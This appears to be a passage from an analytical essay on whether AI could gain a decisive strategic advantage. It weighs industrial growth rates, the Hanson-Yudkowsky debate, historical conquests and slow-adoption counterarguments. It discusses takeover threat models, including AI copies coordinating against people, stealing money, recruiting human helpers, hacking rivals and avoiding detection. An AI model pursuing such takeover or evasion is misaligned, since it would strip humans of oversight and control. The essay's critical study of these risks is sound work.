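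The full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* allows for poorer ores, and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. It gives a growth rate between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, depending on how many hours the factories run. Dividing ln 2 by these rates gives doubling times of about 14 and 9 months. Binder estimates that a doubling would take about 20 months if the owners reinvested only half of the output.

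The calculation assumes no technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. Today's economy grows much more slowly, largely because there aren't enough workers to staff new factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce instead of investing it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods of any period since 1947, which gives an estimate of four to eight months.

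Better technology might reduce the doubling time further, but energy sets a minimum. If a power system takes time *P* to generate the energy that went into making it, it can't double in less than about 0.7*P*. In an economy that ran on today's solar farms, *P* would be about 1.6 years, so the doubling time would be at least 13 months. In Part 4, Binder designs a much lighter system, in which the panels are thin plastic films pinned to the ground and nothing has to last more than a year. Including batteries, 1,000 kilometres of power lines and the factories that make it all, this system could double in about 16 days.

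Knowledge of physical law would help an agent find such a design, but the agent would still need energy to make the materials. Chemistry sets a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Most of Binder's improvement comes from using less material.

The most extreme estimates deserve less trust. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, based partly on an analogy with fruit flies and rats and partly on the assumption that costs keep falling as production grows. The second method gives a doubling time of a few hours under moderate assumptions about costs, and less than a second under aggressive ones. The latter is implausible because a finished robot could hardly move out of the way of the next one in that time.

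### Metals, chips and a slow start

Mining is the most obvious objection to a doubling every year, and copper is a good test. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with today's solar technology would take about 20 billion tons of copper. Known and estimated deposits hold about 6.6 billion. They answer that ordinary rock contains far more copper in total. But ordinary rock is only about 0.006% copper. Binder notes that below about 0.1%, copper atoms are thought to be locked inside other minerals, and getting them out could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

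Aluminium is a better answer. It is plentiful, and an aluminium cable that carries the same current as a copper one is thicker but weighs half as much. Mining is about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Oil is harder to replace. Building the equipment for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining oil, and an economy that switched to electricity at present costs would take closer to two years to double.

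Some materials have no such easy substitute, and the tables may not show them. One commenter on Part 1 estimates that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, and electronics depend on gold. Others expect the most advanced computer chips to limit overall growth, because the machines that make them are extremely complicated and slow to build. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy would need, and that a larger chip industry could make up for slow deliveries. But he concedes that he hasn't studied the question in detail, and that his figures, which are averaged over 402 industries, could miss a shortage of an essential part within one of them.

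A few jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do that one. But they would have to learn it quickly, which is doubtful if the task is repairing a chip-making machine.

The first doubling would be slower than the later ones because, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to switch at once. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. These estimates assume that people allow the expansion and invest heavily in it. Similarly, a commenter on a Forethought podcast with Binder argues that his work shows rapid growth is possible but provides very little evidence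 about how likely it is.

All of these estimates describe whole economies, but the agent in the thought experiments usually starts with much less. An agent with a $10 million laboratory would need about 19 doublings to match the equipment of American manufacturing. That would take 19 years at one doubling a year, or about ten months at one every 16 days, but the faster rate would require everything the laboratory needed to double as fast as Binder's solar panels. If the agent still had to buy its chips, its growth would be limited by how many its suppliers were able and willing to sell it.

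## From new technology to power over others

An agent that can build quickly may still fail to get its way. Its rivals may know the same physics, copy its machines, buy them, or bomb its factory before it grows very large. To have outsized power, the agent has to overcome all its rivals together. Its chances depend on how far ahead it gets and what it can do before they catch up.

### What a lead is worth

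Suppose two groups both double their capacity in a time *T*, and one started earlier by a time *L*. The leader always has 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's capacity. With a six-month lead, this is a factor of 2⁶, or 64, if *T* is a month, but only 1.4 if *T* is a year.

| Lead | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
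| 6 months | 64 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 4 years | 280 trillion | 16 | 1.16 |

Leads in major technologies have often lasted months or years. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later. The Soviet Union launched a satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed in under four months. If capacity doubled every year, a four-month lead would give the leader 1.26 times the capacity it would otherwise have, which a slightly larger rival could easily match. If capacity doubled every month, the same lead would give it 16 times the capacity.

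The agent in the thought experiments usually starts far smaller than its opponents. A group with a thousandth of everyone else's capacity must double about ten more times than they do to catch up. If its capacity doubles every month while theirs doubles every year, it gains eleven doublings on them a year and catches up in about eleven months. If its capacity doubles every six months, it gains only one doubling a year and takes about ten years.

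Copying helps rivals less when growth is fast. If they reproduce every advance six months late, they stay six months behind, and the table shows how large a disadvantage that is. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2019) argues that one project could dominate despite trade, theft and coalitions of close followers, which are commonly expected to prevent it. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. The world economy most recently took 19 years to double. If it doubled every year instead, a six-month lead would equal nine and a half years of growth at the old rate.

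IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which examines how China might respond to an American superintelligence, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good, China would probably keep its power. But the paper adds that a small lead could widen quickly once one side had automated AI research.

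### The leading force

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler used "leading force" to mean whoever first reached a breakthrough such as the assembler. He expected assemblers to turn a prototype weapon into an arsenal with unprecedented speed, because they could build copies of themselves as well as the weapons. He also feared that a state with such tools would no longer need its people as workers or soldiers. He wanted democracies to make such a breakthrough first and use their lead to build "active shields", automated defences against dangerous replicators.

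Mark Gubrud, in a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, also took assemblers seriously but doubted that one side's strength would bring safety. He argued that countries would ultimately need an integrated international security system, and that failing to consider one put them on course for the next world war. A country that expects its rival's arsenal to grow a thousandfold has a strong reason to attack while the arsenal is still small. Others would have the same reason to attack a lone agent early, if they noticed it in time.

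### UberTool and the world economy

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked readers of his blog to imagine UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would give anyone even a little confidence in such a plan. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the dispute with Yudkowsky that followed.

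The nearest real case Hanson could think of was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped them much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

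Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap tends to be large when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It tends to be small when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they buy parts from one another, since the winner's suppliers then gain too. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every other. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson thought was mainly because information had become harder to contain.

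Hanson made a more general objection in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). He argued that people who write about the future habitually expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. The modern world is rich because places specialise and trade, and regions cut off from others have grown more slowly. A factory that could make anything, including itself, would need automated quality control, waste disposal and error recovery as well as control over atoms. By Hanson's figures, manufacturing equipment then accounted for about 5% of output, so a technology that made only that equipment free would save about 5% of the economy's costs.

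Yudkowsky replied in *Total Nano Domination* that a group's improvements build on one another only through the things it makes itself. Someone in Engelbart's position could improve his software, but he had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and he couldn't make either better or cheaper. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart could have taken over the world even with his own chips and electricity, because he didn't think computers helped people improve computers enough to keep the process going. But a group with advanced molecular machines could make its own computers and solar cells from common materials, so each improvement would speed up everything else it did. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone in 1950 could have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back in time, since nobody had the factories to make more. He thought a factory that could copy itself, sent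 back with a library of finished designs, might have been enough.

He then raised several objections to his own scenario. Suppose a hundred groups are racing to build self-copying machines and one succeeds a week before the others. Its machines might cover the Earth in that week, but to win a war the group would also need weapons or means of surveillance, and designing those could take longer than a week. Yudkowsky also thought Drexler had been too optimistic about debugging, since it still takes millions of people to make computers do what programmers want, even though programmers control every bit.

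Self-copying also comes in degrees. One country's machines might make 90% of their own parts, while another's make 99% but still need a chip from an outside supplier. The second country would have much cheaper factories, but once it was using every chip its supplier could deliver, it would add factories at a steady rate instead of doubling their number. Its rivals would be close behind and still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky accepted that the world might therefore reach molecular nanotechnology gradually, without any state gaining a sudden advantage.

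He was more worried about what might come next. He imagined a world that already has molecular factories, where one team gets simulations of human researchers working a day before anyone else. At 10,000 times human speed, the simulated researchers would do about a year's thinking in 50 minutes and could use it to make themselves faster. Hanson asked whether this required factories that doubled in much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that the team would hardly need to manufacture anything, because roughly a cubic metre of such computers and a megawatt of power would be enough.

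One reader pointed out that if intelligence has a ceiling, a team with a 30-minute head start reaches it only 30 minutes before its rivals. The calculation of leads has the same limit, since two groups that reach the same maximum size end up equal. Another reader replied that the leader could use those 30 minutes to break into its rivals' computers. A temporary advantage can become permanent, but only if the leader can use it to do something decisive before its rivals catch up.

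Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that extreme self-sufficiency is physically possible and doubted only that people would choose it over the benefits of trade. An agent bent on domination might choose it anyway. It would still face the disadvantage Hanson described, because it would have to rediscover or steal the many small improvements that its rivals were getting from each other. Neither man had a measurement that could settle whether a closed set of tools could improve faster than a world economy many times its size.

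### A decisive advantage

Bostrom gave the winner's position its current name, decisive strategic advantage, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that whether one project gained it would depend on how long the climb to superintelligence took. If the climb took days or weeks, two projects would probably not be making it at the same time, but if it took decades, several probably would be. For anything in between, he thought either was possible.

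The closest real precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use it to take over the world, and it may not have been able to. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. The Soviet Union had recently won a war despite losing territory that was home to about two-fifths of its people. The value of the weapon also depended heavily on the country that had it. A reader of *Total Nano Domination* asked whether Panama could have conquered the world as the only nuclear power. Another reader answered that nobody would have attacked Panama, but that it had too few people and too few ways to deliver the bombs to conquer the world.

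Restraint also played a part in American policy. Bostrom suspected that an AI might show less of it, since a government has to persuade officials and allies and worries about what might go wrong. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that doesn't care about people and values trading with them at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000. He argued that it would take over if it could.

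That comparison leaves out the chance of failure. If a failed attempt were worth 0, the AI would try whenever its chance of success was above 1%. If failure were worth −1,000, perhaps because its rivals would destroy everything it had built, the AI would need a chance of success slightly above 50%. A credible threat of retaliation could therefore deter such an AI for as long as its rivals could carry it out.

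Yudkowsky thought the danger depended on what he called the technological landscape. If the landscape is smooth, nobody can dominate even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steep, one group can pull ahead by refusing to share, but sharing prevents this. If it has cliffs, a single discovery can let one group take over even after years of sharing. He placed nanotechnology in the middle category and AI in the last. Hanson thought that calling a technology winner-take-all could help make it so, because each group would prepare for war on the assumption that the others were doing the same.

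### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Small groups have sometimes overcome millions of people. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as evidence that fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning can lead to dominance. They point out that the conquistadors had essentially the same brains as the people they conquered, whereas an AI's might be far better.

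Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell within two and a half years. But even after he had absorbed most of an expedition of more than 800 Spaniards sent to arrest him, the Aztecs drove him out in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then reached the city and killed many of its people, including the new emperor. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

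Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and many of his subjects were glad to see him fall. Even so, an Inca rebellion nearly retook Cusco in 1536, and the last independent Inca state survived until 1572. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victories mostly to disease and to divisions among the native peoples. He thinks steel swords also helped, and that guns and horses mattered less.

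Disease can't explain every case. Kokotajlo has also written about Afonso de Albuquerque, who took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 for Portugal with forces of at most a few thousand men. The people he attacked already lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But a local corsair helped him at Goa, and he won control of ports and sea routes, not the large inland states.

Opponents also adapted when they had time. In southern Chile the Mapuche began using horses, changed their tactics, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land for as long as Spain ruled the rest of the country.

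The Spanish conquest of Mexico is good evidence that a small group can overturn a large society, but weaker evidence that better technology is enough. The Spaniards found people who already had armies and grievances and got them to do most of the fighting, without first building an industry of their own in Mexico. An AI that was good at persuasion might do something similar without any new machines. But it would face people who had read about Cortés, and it would have to find a division deep enough to exploit.

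### Possibility, lower bound and forecast

Writers use the argument from physics to support claims of very different strength. The most modest claim is that an agent could in principle be far more powerful than people. The argument supports this claim well, because anyone who denies the claim has to explain what stops machines from being faster, stronger or easier to copy than people.

The known limits don't change this much. Genewein and colleagues' list of limits also includes inexact measurements and questions that no procedure can answer, and they use it to argue that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. But it's hard to tell from the list which particular feats are possible. It's even harder to tell how much power an agent could gain over others, because its rivals face the same limits and it could still outmatch them within those limits.

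Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he uses nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He reasons that if it could build molecular machines capable of defeating humanity, its best plan must be at least that good. A flaw in one design therefore doesn't show that people would be safe, since the superintelligence could choose another. This is a sensible way to reason about an opponent who plans better than you do.

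But a lower bound is only as reliable as the plan that sets it, and every step of that plan has to work. Drexler's calculations describe what a finished machine could do, but they don't show that an agent with today's laboratories could build the first one, or build it before anyone interfered. If each prototype takes a month and the project needs fifty, the plan sets a lower bound on what the agent could achieve in about four years but gives little information about what it could achieve in one.

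The strongest claim is a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Others say much the same in different words. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing rarely use Bostrom's term, and quotes Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" as an example of what they say instead.

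Aschenbrenner compares a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, which he attributes to military technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's. For a lead of one or two years to give the same advantage, military technology would have to advance ten to thirty times as fast as usual. Designing, testing and mass-producing weapons would all have to speed up. If only design did, the advantage would be smaller until the factories caught up.

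A force can also win battles and still not get what it wants. American forces helped drive the Taliban from power in Afghanistan within about two months in 2001, but the Taliban retook the country twenty years later. An occupier needs people's cooperation, which they can withhold for a long time. Withholding it gives little protection against an agent that wants people dead or disarmed and doesn't need their cooperation.

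### Danger without molecular machines

The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on any of these feats. In the comments on *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky called nanotechnology the "simpler and less worrisome case" and accepted that it might arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage. His concern about AI didn't require a single winner. Several AIs might advance together, share their discoveries and divide the world among themselves without including people, in which case a balance of power would protect only the AIs.

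In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, considers AIs that are only about as capable as people. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy. He estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. If the copies worked together against people, they would have the numbers and skills of a large nation and could operate anywhere with computers. They could earn or steal money, recruit human helpers and secure a base before risking open conflict.

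More recent figures support this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, the world could run ten billion copies of a system for every one it can run today. They warn that each of the three rates is uncertain, and that newer systems might need much more computing power, which would use up much of the gain. Their study also leaves out progress in robotics, and without robots the copies would still depend on people for physical work.

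A software attack needs no new factory and can spread as fast as the network allows. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Each would let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. The AI also drafted repairs, so the same skill helps defenders. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly people install the repairs.

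Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might lose their influence bit by bit, without any attack, as companies and governments came to rely on AI instead of workers, voters and soldiers. No single AI system would need to be ahead of the others. Drexler worried about something similar in 1986, but the replacements he described depended on assemblers, whereas these could be ordinary software and robots that managers bought to cut costs.

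Karnofsky's argument assumes that the copies share a goal that conflicts with what people want and that they coordinate without being caught, while Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments let the change happen. Showing that diamond is hard to build with would not refute either argument.

### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that this would happen quickly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products that use it, and adopting those products. Adoption takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, especially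 where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence of safety.

They also think that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People today have roughly the same brains as their ancestors thousands of years ago but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, people will keep gaining power as their tools, including AI, improve. An AI that tried to seize power would first have to get it from people, who could withhold access, watch what it did and use other AIs to check it.

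This is a strong reply to forecasts in which a brilliant design changes the world by itself. Hospitals, armies and power companies buy new equipment slowly, and an agent that needs their cooperation has to wait. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky's scenario, because a group that made all its own tools wouldn't need customers. The history of electric motors shows how long willing buyers took to benefit from a new machine, but not how long they could have resisted an owner who used it against them.

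Slow adoption also protects people less if those who are cautious risk losing to their rivals. A general who doubts a new system may install it anyway if he thinks the other side already has. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for industries where a careful firm can survive than for an arms race.

Their view also draws attention to dangers that stories about godlike machines tend to distract from. A reader who finds self-copying nanomachines far-fetched may dismiss the whole subject, including the chance that ordinary AI helps a small group steal an election or a general stage a coup. A government that plans only for a sudden takeover might watch for secret laboratories and pay little attention to who controls the software in its own ministries.
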